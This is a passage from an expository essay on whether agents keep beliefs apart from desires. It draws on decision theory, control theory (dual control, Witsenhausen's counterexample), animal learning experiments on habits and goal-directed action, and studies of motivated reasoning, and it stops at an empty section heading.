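This distribution is all the planner needs from the past, provided that the agent remembers what it has seen and done. The formula for estimating it contains no utilities. Unlike the helmsman's controller, however, the planner cannot ignore uncertainty.

### What free evidence is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that if an agent updates by Bayes's rule and maximises expected utility, looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers its expected utility.

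Without looking out of the window, the walker does best to carry the umbrella and lose 1. Half the mornings are grey, and on those the walker still carries it and loses 1. On clear mornings, when the walker's credence in rain is 0.1, the walker leaves it behind and loses 0.5 on average. Looking first reduces the expected loss from 1 to 0.75.

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the general proof. Someone who chooses without looking has to pick one act A for every possible finding E. Someone who looks can pick the best act for each finding, and is free to pick the same one every time:

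$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_A EU(A\mid E_k)\;\ge\;\max_A \sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(A\mid E_k)$$

The two sides are equal if one act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be. Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Now suppose the sky is grey and a free forecast is always right. The walker carries the umbrella only on the 40% of such days when it rains, so the expected loss falls from 1 to 0.4. A wishful walker, whose credence in rain is 0.1 when it should be 0.4, does worse than someone with no forecast because he leaves the umbrella at home. He loses 2 on average, twice what he would lose by carrying it.

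His wishful thinking also makes him undervalue the forecast, so he sees less reason to check it. By his own credence, checking would reduce his expected loss by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1, while at the real odds it would reduce it by 1.6, from 2 to 0.4.

Good's theorem has exceptions. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Schwarz considers a reader who can find out who the villain is before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The information is free, but it spoils the novel. In another of his cases, someone can look out of the window before choosing between two boxes, but a reliable predictor has put less money in the boxes if she expected them to look. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists further conditions. It also credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that when someone acquires information, other people's responses can leave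 people worse off. For example, an insurer might charge more to a customer who has taken a genetic test.

These are reasons not to look at evidence, but they don't justify misreading evidence one already has. The crime novel is still a problem for the confinement claim, because the reader cares about what she believes as well as what happens. The same is true of a patient who would rather not hear her prognosis.

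### Actions that also inform

Unlike the helmsman's steering, many actions affect how much a person knows. Suppose a woman in an unfamiliar shower finds the water 10 degrees too cold. Each notch on the tap changes the temperature by one degree, but she thinks turning the tap to the right is equally likely to make the water hotter or colder. She can adjust it twice, and after each adjustment her loss is the square of the remaining error.

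Her best estimate of the effect of a notch to the right is zero, the average of +1 and −1. If she treats this estimate as the truth, she has no reason to touch the tap, and her squared errors add up to 100 + 100 = 200. If she turns it one notch, the error becomes 9 or 11, and the squared error is (81 + 121)/2 = 101 on average. She then knows which way is hot and can remove the whole error with the second turn, so the average total stays at 101.

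Control theorists call the policy of treating the best estimate as the truth *certainty equivalence*. It is optimal for the helmsman, but it gives the bather nearly twice the loss of the best policy. Caution doesn't help her either. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) examines a similar one-variable problem and finds that a controller that simply acts less when it is uncertain may never act, and so never learn. The best first action in that problem is a small move in either direction.

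The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum gave the name *dual control* to actions that both steer a system and probe it. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse argued that, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, certainty equivalence holds if and only if actions have no probing role, meaning that they don't affect the uncertainty of later estimates. Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel later found a counterexample to the "only if" half, showing that certainty equivalence can hold in some systems where actions do affect that uncertainty.

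Separating estimation from control can fail badly when the agent's actions influence what its sensors pick up. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) proves that the separated controller can then be locally the worst choice, so that any small change to it would be an improvement.

The bather has her evidence because she wanted hot water and turned the tap, but that desire should not affect what she concludes when the water gets colder. So in dual control, an agent's desires can legitimately influence how she inquires, but not her credences.

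### When one person's action is another's evidence

In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen found a problem with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic penalties in which a separated, linear design is not the best. In one version, Anna sees the exact position of a marker on a line, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. She can move the marker, for a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the distance. Ben then gets a reading of the new position, with an error of variance 1, and guesses where the marker is. The square of his error is added to the pair's shared penalty, and Anna can't tell him what she saw.

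If Anna always moves the marker by a fixed proportion of its distance from 0, the pair pay at least 0.96 on average. They do much better if she moves it to +5 or −5, whichever is nearer. Her moves then cost about 0.40, and Ben almost never guesses wrong because he knows the marker can be in only two places, ten units apart.

This breaks the separation because Ben's best way of reading his instrument depends on the costs. If the cost of moving the marker were high, Anna would leave it almost where it was, and Ben would do badly by guessing +5 whenever the reading was positive. Let k² be the cost per squared unit of movement, so that k is 0.2 in the example. In *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, Lu and Li (2026) proved that for markers that start with a standard deviation of 5, linear rules are best only when k is at least about 1.98. Below that, Anna's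 best rule is nonlinear, and so irregular that no algebraic formula describes it exactly.

A forgetful person can be in this situation alone. A man turns his pill bottle upside down each morning after taking a pill. In the evening he can't remember taking it, but he concludes from the upturned bottle that he did. He can conclude this only because he knows what he was trying to do in the morning. He and Ben both use desires in their estimates as facts about whoever acted earlier. Neither has to want the conclusion to be true, so their credences still shouldn't depend on which answer they prefer.

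### Testing the classical sandwich

The philosopher Susan Hurley gave the name "classical sandwich" to a common picture of the mind in which perception and action are the slices of bread and cognition is the filling. It goes with Jerry Fodor's view that perceptual systems are modules, closed off from most of what a person believes and wants. Baltieri and Buckley (2018), in *The modularity of action and perception revisited*, use the separation principle to make this picture precise enough to test. They list five conditions:

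- The environment and the senses obey linear laws.
- The noise is Gaussian.
- The agent knows how large the noise is.
- Costs are quadratic.
- The estimator has access to everything that pushes the system, including the agent's own actions.

Baltieri and Buckley show that constant feedback between perception and action is not enough reason to reject the sandwich model, though defenders of embodied cognition often do so on those grounds. The helmsman gets feedback at every step, but his estimator and controller are still completely separate.

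Living things hardly ever meet the first four conditions exactly, but Baltieri and Buckley allow that organisms may meet them approximately. They argue that the fifth condition can't be met approximately, because a copy of the motor commands either reaches the estimator or doesn't. Neuroscientists have known for decades that signals run from motor to sensory areas, but they disagree about what those signals contain. The all-or-nothing claim seems too strong, because a helmsman who knew his own steering only roughly could treat the unknown part as an extra gust and adjust his estimator gain.

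Outside forces that the agent has no model of cause more trouble. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, simulated an agent that had to bring a one-kilogram block to rest at a target on a frictionless surface. In five runs from random starting points, the separated controller estimated the block's movements accurately and stopped it at the target. When they added a force that the agent didn't model, the estimates went wrong and the block moved away from the target. The helmsman would have similar trouble in a current he didn't know about. If the current carried the boat 1 metre to the right at each step, the boat would settle about 2.24 metres to the right of the line, while he would think it was 1.62 metres.

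Their alternative uses active inference, a theory in which acting is a kind of inference. The agent predicts its sensations from a model in which an imaginary spring and damper pull the block to the target and slow it down. It acts to reduce the mismatch between those predictions and its readings. Its estimates of position and velocity are very inaccurate because the goal is built into them, but the block reaches the target and stays there even after the force begins. The agent succeeds because it pushes harder the longer an error lasts. Engineers call this *integral control*, and experiments suggest that the bacterium *E. coli* uses it to adapt to its chemical surroundings.

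The simulation shows that an agent can act well on estimates distorted by its goals, but the distortion isn't what overcame the force. A separated controller can also handle a steady force if engineers add integral control or treat the force as another hidden quantity to estimate. A helmsman who keeps finding his boat to the right of where he predicted can infer that there is a current. Baltieri and Buckley reply that such learning takes time, which an animal may not have when conditions change quickly. That is a good reason to expect some non-modular mechanisms in animals, but simulating a block provides no evidence of how common they are.

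### Leaving things out

The separation principle also assumes that the agent can model everything relevant, but as Pollock's count of possible states showed, no agent can consider them all. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which *Nature* published in 2022, tested whether people choose what to represent according to what they are trying to do. They defined the value of a simplified representation c as

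$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

Here π_c is the best plan for someone who considers only the items in c, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real situation, and |c| is the number of items. In a maze where each step lowers U by 1, an obstacle is worth representing if ignoring it would add more than one step to the route, so an obstacle in a corner that no sensible route passes through can be left out.

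In the first experiment, 161 people each used arrow keys to move a dot through twelve mazes, each an 11 × 11 grid with seven visible obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model picked out, with ratings rising by 0.133 on a scale from 0 to 1 for each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction. The increase was similar (0.115) among 162 other people who had to plan the whole route in advance because the obstacles vanished after the first step.

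To test whether people simply remember the obstacles they passed, Ho and colleagues designed four mazes with obstacles that mattered to the choice of route but lay far from the best one, such as a wall blocking a tempting shortcut. After navigating the mazes, 78 people had to say which of two locations had held an obstacle. The model predicted both how often they were right and how confident they were.

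Two other groups saw the same mazes without having to plan. One group of 88 looked at them while watching for a red dot, and another of 80 followed breadcrumbs along earlier participants' routes. The model still predicted the planners' memories after Ho and colleagues controlled for what these groups remembered. In other versions, with 167 and 179 people, the obstacles stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them. People tended to uncover the obstacles the model picked out, and to look at them for longer.

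Ho and colleagues also compared their model with ten other predictors, including several search methods and an obstacle's distance from various landmarks. The model helped explain all nine of their measures, but it wasn't always the best predictor. In the first experiment, leaving out the distance from the participant's path worsened the fit about twice as much as leaving out the model did. In the mazes designed to separate these two predictors, the model mattered more.

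It is less clear how people find a good simplification. Ho and colleagues got their predictions by having a computer solve the maze with each of the 128 subsets of the seven obstacles, but a person who could do that would not need to simplify. Ho and colleagues present the model as a standard for what people should represent, and leave open how people come close to it.

These experiments show that goals influence how people represent a problem, but not that goals influence credence. Someone can leave an obstacle out of a plan and still believe it is there, just as a driver whose map omits the hills needn't think the town is flat. The results also count against wishful thinking. Someone in a hurry to reach the goal would most like the obstacles on the short route not to exist. If that wish lowered people's credence in those obstacles, they should have noticed and remembered them least, but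 they noticed and remembered them best.

When something is out of view, it is harder to tell whether a person has left it out of a plan or doesn't believe in it. In the model's mathematics, a plan that omits an obstacle predicts that the dot will pass straight through it. Similarly, a house buyer who never thinks about flooding chooses as though the chance of a flood were zero, even if she would give a higher figure when asked.

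## Habits, goals and the evidence from animal learning

Unlike people, animals cannot tell an experimenter what they believe, so psychologists have had to test for a separate world model by designing situations in which an animal with one would behave differently from an animal without one. An early method was to let a rat learn about a maze when it had no use for the information.

### Learning a maze for nothing

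In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze of fourteen T-shaped junctions, where one turn led onwards and the other to a dead end. They counted each rat's wrong turns over 17 days. One group found food at the end every day, and a second group never did. A third group found nothing for the first ten days, then food on every run from the eleventh.

Many psychologists at the time followed Edward Thorndike, who held that a reward "stamps in" a connection between a stimulus and a response. If learning were only this, the third group should have improved slowly from day 11, as the first group had from day 1. But its errors dropped sharply on day 12, after a single rewarded run. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, shows these rats making slightly fewer errors from then on than the rats that had found food all along. They had apparently learned the layout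 in the first ten days, when they had no reason to use it. Psychologists call this *latent learning*, and Tolman took it as evidence that rats form a "cognitive map".

The rats that never found food also improved a little, so something else may have rewarded them, such as getting out of the maze. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory textbooks, lists as one of their errors the claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. But the two-stage picture is compatible with rats having some motive while they learn, as long as they store facts in a form they can later use for a new goal, which the third group did.

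Tolman's most famous evidence for maps is weaker. In 1946 he and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked the path and opened 18 new ones. Of the 53 rats whose choices they counted, 19 took the path that led almost straight to where the food had been. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 versions of this experiment and found shortcutting above chance in only 17% of them. In 32%, the animals favoured paths next to the one they had learned. The evidence that rats have something like a view from above is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they know which turn leads where, and knowing that is enough for planning.

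### Spoiling the reward

Tolman's rats learned the facts before they had a use for them. In *outcome devaluation*, experimenters teach an action first and then change what the animal wants. Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), did it in three steps:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind that didn't depend on pressing.
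2. The experimenters gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the others an aversion to the free food, by making them ill after they ate it.
3. The rats went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing, and the experimenters counted their presses.

The rats that had developed an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing the lever pressed it less than the other group did. General illness can't explain this difference, because both groups had been ill.

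The lever delivers nothing in the third step because, if pellets still arrived, a rat with no world model could learn from experience that pressing now leads to something nasty. Without pellets, the rat has never had a press followed by food it dislikes. To press less, it has to combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now disgusting. This is a simple practical inference, of a kind that Millikan's chick doesn't need when it runs to the hen's call.

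A companion test changes the effect of pressing but not the rat's desire for food. The experimenters start to deliver food just as often when the rat doesn't press as when it does. A rat that presses to get food should then press less. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, define an action as *goal-directed* if it depends on both knowing what the action brings and currently wanting it. Rats that pass both tests are good evidence for the distinctness claim, at least as applied to simple states in animals.

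But after long training on a single lever, perhaps fifteen daily sessions rather than four, rats often keep pressing for food they no longer want (Drummond and Niv, 2024, *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*). Psychologists call such actions *habits*. People have them too, as when someone who has moved house drives to the old address while talking to a passenger.

Habits are hard to fit with Smith's argument that every motive includes a desire, because the overtrained rat presses the lever with no present desire for what it brings. A Humean could say that the rat simply wants to press the lever, but this "desire" is hard to tell apart from a tendency to press, and it can produce the action without any belief about pellets.

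### Two ways to value an action

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) explained goal-directed and habitual behaviour with two methods from reinforcement learning, the mathematics of learning from reward. In *model-based* control, an animal works out an action's consequences from a world model. In *model-free* control, it uses stored values of past actions.

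Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in situation s. A model-based animal knows T(s, a, s′), the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and it knows what each final outcome is worth. It values an action by looking ahead and assuming that it will choose well later:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

At the end of the sequence, Q is just the worth of the outcome. A model-free animal doesn't know T. After each action it receives a reward r (which may be zero), finds itself in s′, and corrects its stored value:

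$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\,r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between how well things went and how well the animal expected them to go. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the animal corrects in one step.

Suppose a lever press brings a pellet 80% of the time and a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat. After enough practice, both methods give the press a value of about 8.

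| | Model-based rat | Model-free rat |
|---|---|---|
| What it remembers | A press brings a pellet 80% of the time; a pellet is worth 10 | A press is worth 8 |
| Value of a press | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Value after illness makes a pellet worth −5 | 0.8 × −5 = −4 | 8 |
| Value after it learns, without pressing, that the lever no longer works | 0 | 8 |

If α is 0.1, the model-free rat's first unrewarded press in the test lowers the value only to 8 + 0.1 × (0 − 8) = 7.2. The value would fall by the same amount if the rat still liked the pellets.

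The model-free rat can't do better because its memory no longer holds the parts that made up the 8. An 80% chance of something worth 10 leaves the same record as a 40% chance of something worth 20. In Jeffrey's decision theory, an observer can't recover a patient's credences and utilities from the patient's preferences, even if the patient has both. Here there is nothing to recover. Stored values merge fact and desire, so only the model-based rat has two stages. (A habit is not wishful thinking, though, because the model-free rat has no separate credence for its desires to distort.)

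The same formula shows why latent learning is hard to explain with stored values alone. When a model-free rat first finds food at the end of Tolman's maze, only the value of the last turn rises. On the next run the value of the turn before it rises, and so on, so the change would take fourteen runs to reach the first junction, whereas the real rats improved by the next day. Resting rats replay earlier routes in the hippocampus, sometimes backwards, and Dolan and Dayan discuss the idea that this spreads new values without new runs. But an animal that can do this has kept a record of which place follows which, and that record is already part of a world model.

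An animal might need both methods because each makes different errors. Planning uses experience efficiently, but it is slow, and its errors grow with every step the animal looks ahead. Looking up a stored value is quick, but the value is reliable only after a lot of practice. Daw and colleagues proposed that the method with the less uncertain estimate takes control. In their simulations, planning controlled lever pressing early in training and stored values took over later. Planning kept control longer when the simulated rat had two actions that led to two different foods, as it does in real rats.

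Planning should also last longer for actions close to the reward, because there is less to work out. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment in which Bernard Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain for food, and tested them when they were full. The rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. Similarly, a person might walk to the fridge out of habit, open it and then realise they aren't hungry. Daw and colleagues found the evidence about closeness to the reward less persuasive than the rest.

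Studies of brain damage give clearer evidence that goal-directed and habitual control are separate. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, still respond to devaluation after long training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, do not respond to it even after short training. Each kind of damage removes one kind of control and leaves the other, so the two probably depend on at least partly different circuits.

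### How separate the two systems are

It is less certain that practice reliably turns goal-directed actions into habits. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes this effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans, but some experiments conflict with it. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, devaluing the reward did not change rats' behaviour after two or eight training sessions, but did after sixteen. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol still pressed the lever less after drinking their fill, even with at least 100 training sessions.

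The reward schedule may explain some of this. The alcohol came after a certain number of presses, so pressing more brought more of it. Habits form most readily when food becomes available after a certain time, which makes extra presses mostly useless. But the rats that took sixteen sessions to become sensitive were on a time-based schedule, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation. There seem to be two kinds of control, but the number of training sessions doesn't determine which one an animal will use.

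Most research on people uses the *two-step task*, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. In a version for children, the player picks one of two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet the rest of the time. The player then asks one of two aliens there for treasure. Each alien's chance of having treasure changes slowly over time.

Suppose the blue ship makes a rare trip to the red planet and an alien there hands over treasure. A model-free player becomes more likely to pick the blue ship again because picking it led to a reward, while a model-based player becomes more likely to pick the other ship because it usually flies to the red planet. Adults' choices typically look like a mixture of the two, and they look more model-free when people do a second demanding task at the same time. Dolan and Dayan report that signals in the ventral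 striatum, which researchers had associated with model-free prediction errors, also followed errors calculated from model-based predictions. One suggestion is that the model-based system trains the model-free one.

In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued that the apparent mixture of model-based and model-free choices may come largely from players misunderstanding the task. They simulated players who planned from a mistaken world model, for example one in which choosing a certain symbol at the first step brings bad luck at the second. The standard analysis classed these players as partly model-free, although they had no model-free component. When Feher da Silva and Hare gave real people fuller instructions, with a story that explained why the rare trips happen, those people's choices became almost entirely model-based. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world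 decision-making via the hippocampus* also warns that current experiments sometimes give wrong estimates of how much people use each strategy.

This is a serious criticism of the two-step task, because a player who plans from a false model is still using both stages. The criticism doesn't affect the evidence from rats that keep working for food they don't want, or from brain damage.

### Predictions that keep old desires

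An animal can also store predictions separately from rewards without having a full world model. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed the *successor representation*, which records how often the animal can expect to visit each place in the future, starting from where it is. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* sets it out, the expected visits to s′ from s are

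$$M^{\pi}(s,s')=E_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,I(s_t=s')\,\middle|\,s_0=s\right]$$

I is 1 when the animal is at s′ and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later visits less weight. The value of a place is then the sum of what each possible later place is worth, weighted by these visits:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s'}M^{\pi}(s,s')\,R(s')$$

If the food in one place goes bad, the animal needs to update only the R for that place, and every value that depends on it changes at once. The animal can learn M through prediction errors much like those of a model-free learner, and it doesn't have to search through possible futures. So the successor representation has some of the flexibility of planning with much less computation.

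The successor representation depends on π, the animal's way of behaving when it learned, so it can undervalue a place after rewards change. Suppose a rat can enter a maze from the west, which leads to oats worth 3, or from the east, which leads to a fork with cheese one way and grain the other. The rat used to love cheese, so it turned towards it on nine visits out of ten. Now cheese is worth 0 to it and grain is worth 10. Ignoring the discount γ, the successor representation gives the east entrance a value of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the rat goes west for the oats. A planner would see that it could turn towards the grain, and would value the east entrance at 10.

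This rat keeps its predictions separate from its rewards, but it expects to end up at the cheese because of a desire it no longer has. This breaks the independence claim in an unusual way, because the old desire influenced what the rat did, and its actions determined what it learned to expect. This isn't wishful thinking, since the expectation doesn't come from a current wish to reach the cheese.

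Latent learning also depends on how the animal explored beforehand. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, discuss an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored a maze until they reached the empty spot where food would later appear. Others explored for as long but left the maze from wherever they were. Both groups later learned the route to the food faster than rats that hadn't explored, and the first group learned fastest. In simulations, Menezes and colleagues found the same ranking for agents that use a successor representation.

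The simulations show that a successor representation could produce the effect, but other explanations remain. A rat that builds an ordinary map also learns most about the places it visits. Menezes and colleagues gave the first kind of agent extra rehearsal of the goal location to imitate the time that rats spend shut in the goal box, and this may account for some of its advantage.

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues published a more direct test, in people, which *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes. Participants learn two sequences of three pictures, A–B–C followed by a large reward and D–E–F followed by a small one. They then see the sequences only from B and E onward, with one of two changes. Either the rewards swap, so that B–C now leads to the small reward and E–F to the large one, or the last pictures swap and take their rewards with them, so that B leads to F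 and E leads to C. Finally, participants choose whether to start at A or D, and D is the right choice after either change.

| Learner | When the rewards swap | When the last pictures swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Still chooses A | Still chooses A |
| Successor representation | Switches to D | Still chooses A |
| Model-based | Switches to D | Switches to D |

People adjusted after both changes, but less well when the pictures had swapped. Neither a pure planner nor a pure successor representation predicts this, so Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine the two. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* quotes their description of the result as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". Memory might explain part of the difference, since replacing a learned sequence could be harder than updating what a picture is worth.

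### Needs, cues and cravings

All these models assume that an animal knows what it currently wants when it plans. Experiments on hunger suggest that it may have to learn this. Anthony Dickinson and Balleine showed that rats trained to press a lever when hungry keep pressing when they are full, unless they have previously eaten that food on a full stomach. In *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (1994), they called this *incentive learning*, meaning that an animal has to learn what an outcome is worth in a given state by experiencing it in that state. Robert Rescorla later produced evidence that such experience isn't always necessary.

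If incentive learning is right, a rat plans using a remembered estimate of how good the food is, and that estimate can be wrong. A full rat can still plan as if it wanted pellets. Part of what the two-stage picture counts as desire would then be something the animal learns about itself. Daw and colleagues instead explain the effect by certainty: tasting the food again makes the planning system more certain of a value it already has, so that planning, rather than habit, controls behaviour again. Their account predicts that rats whose habit system has been disabled won't need to taste the food again.

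Cues can work differently. In an experiment published in 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth. The rats learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to deprive the rats of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it eagerly, before they had tasted salt in their new state.

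A simple stored value can't explain this. The lever's value was negative, and multiplying it by a need, however strong, would leave it negative. The rats must have remembered something about *what* the lever predicted, so that their need for salt could give it a new value. Dolan and Dayan suggest that this involves some kind of model-based prediction, though perhaps not the kind that animals use to choose actions. The result supports the separation of fact from desire, but it doesn't fit the idea that the planner has to learn each new value first. Dickinson and Balleine's account allows for both, because needs change the pull of cues directly but change the value of an action's outcome only through learning.

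Berridge and Terry Robinson call the pull of a cue "wanting" and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of getting the reward. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the pull depends on both the cue and the current state of the body, so the smell of food attracts a hungry person much more than a full one. *Does Addiction Have A Subject?* recounts that researchers had long assumed that the dopamine system that addictive drugs target produces pleasure. Berridge and Robinson found that interfering with this system changes how strongly animals want things but doesn't reliably change their pleasure reactions.

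Their theory of addiction is that repeated drug use makes this system oversensitive to drugs and associated cues, so that wanting grows even if liking doesn't. The two-stage picture has a single number for how much an agent wants an outcome, and addiction suggests that this number conflates the pleasure of the outcome, the value a planner gives it and the desire its cues trigger. For example, a smoker who sees someone light up may badly want a cigarette even though he correctly expects not to enjoy it.

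## Intuition, deliberation and where dual-process theories put motivation

A smoker who craves a cigarette he doesn't expect to enjoy seems to have a quick impulse and a slower judgment that disagree. Psychologists have built *dual-process theories* around this kind of contrast. The two kinds of process don't necessarily correspond to the two stages of modelling and planning. If intuition supplied the wishes and deliberation supplied the facts, people could keep their desires out of their beliefs simply by thinking harder.

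Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, distinguish two kinds of thinking. *Type 1* processing is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever something triggers it, and it makes little demand on working memory, which holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. *Type 2* processing needs working memory and involves "cognitive decoupling", or keeping a supposition separate from what one believes. For example, anyone who can read English understands the word "fire" on seeing it, whether they want to or not, but to work out which exit they would use in a fire, they have to imagine one without believing it is happening.

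Many writers also describe Type 1 processing as fast, unconscious and error-prone, and Type 2 as slow, conscious and correct. Evans and Stanovich treat these features as common but not essential, since people can reason through a problem quickly and carelessly. They have dropped the popular names "System 1" and "System 2", because Type 1 processing includes emotional reactions, practised skills and much else, and these don't all belong to a single system. In their theory, Type 1 processing produces a default answer, which Type 2 processing sometimes overrides.

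Some of the evidence for dual-process theories comes from arguments like this one: no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, yet 71% of people accepted the argument as valid. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form whose conclusion was that some millionaires are not rich. When people have to answer quickly or do a second task at the same time, they rely more on whether the conclusion is believable and less on logic. This shift suggests that the pressure doesn't only make the problems harder, since that would make people guess more and weaken both influences.

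In this bias, people's existing beliefs influence how they judge an argument. Desire has little to do with it, because hardly anyone cares whether some addictive things are not cigarettes.

### Four combinations

People can use either intuition or deliberation both to find out facts and to choose what to do. All four combinations can occur during a single car trip.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
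| Finding out facts | The driver sees that the car ahead is slowing | She works out whether she has enough fuel to reach the next town |
| Choosing | Her foot goes to the brake | She weighs the high price of fuel here against the risk of running out |

Type 1 processing includes both automatic actions, such as a driver pressing the brake or the model-free habits of overtrained rats, and judgments of fact, such as seeing that a car is slowing.

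Desires can guide both Type 1 and Type 2 processing. In Stanovich's model, autonomous processes pursue narrow, immediate goals, while a person's longer-term goals guide Type 2 processing. Evans and Stanovich cite a brain-imaging study in which choosing a smaller payment now involved the limbic system, and choosing to wait for a larger one involved frontal regions. Both choices are motivated by a desire for money.

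Intuitive beliefs can also be unwelcome. A nervous flyer feels certain that the plane will crash, and has to remind herself of the accident statistics to calm down. Hume's coward, who believes every report of danger, is a similar case.

Deliberation can also defend a conclusion that someone reached without it. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, but only about 10% of people get it right. Many choose A and 3, apparently because the rule mentions them, and then use Type 2 processing to justify the choice by the logic of the task instead of correcting it.

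### Whether reflective people are less biased

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that people who reflect more might show more political bias, whereas they should show less if the bias comes from unchecked intuition. One voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she can lose her friends' trust by disagreeing with them. She therefore has a reason to agree with them, and the better she reasons, the better she can defend their view.

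Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, tested both predictions on 1,750 American adults, who took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5 cents, and only 13% got it right. The average score was 0.65 out of 3.

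Kahan then asked people to rate, on a six-point scale, how far they agreed that the test was good evidence of open-mindedness. One group heard only that psychologists think it is. A second group also heard that people who accept evidence of climate change had scored higher in a recent study, and a third heard that people who reject it had.

| What people heard | Average rating on the left | Average rating on the right |
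|---|---|---|
| Nothing about climate change | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Those who accept the evidence score higher | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Those who reject the evidence score higher | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Both sides rated the test more favorably when it reflected well on them, by similar amounts. In the third group, the partisan gap in the chance of calling the test valid was 28 percentage points larger (give or take 19) among people with two right answers than among people with none. In the second group, the gap was only 8 points larger, which could easily be due to chance. The results therefore support Kahan's prediction in one of the two conditions.

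The best-known evidence for it comes from *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017). Kahan, Peters and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented trial of a skin cream and asked whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

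Of the patients who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so users did worse. A reader can easily conclude that the cream works, though, because 223 is the biggest number in the table. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped. For two more groups, the table instead compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't, and showed the number of each where crime had gone up or down.

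Across all the versions, 59% of people gave the wrong answer. People who were good with numbers did much better on the skin cream problem, whatever their politics. On the gun ban problem, skill helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's side. In those cases, Kahan and colleagues estimated from their model that highly numerate conservatives were 21 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than less numerate ones. Among liberals, the difference was 32 points. When the right answer was unwelcome, these differences fell to 3 and 11 points, neither clearly different from zero. The gap between partisans who would welcome the right answer and those who wouldn't was therefore larger among the highly numerate (45 points) than among the less numerate (25 points).

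Kahan and colleagues propose that people who like the quick answer stop there, like the house buyer who stops looking after falling for the third house. People who dislike it look again, but only the numerate ones find the mistake. If this is right, desire affects how long people examine the evidence, which is closer to an effect on inquiry than to a direct effect on credence.

### What the replications found

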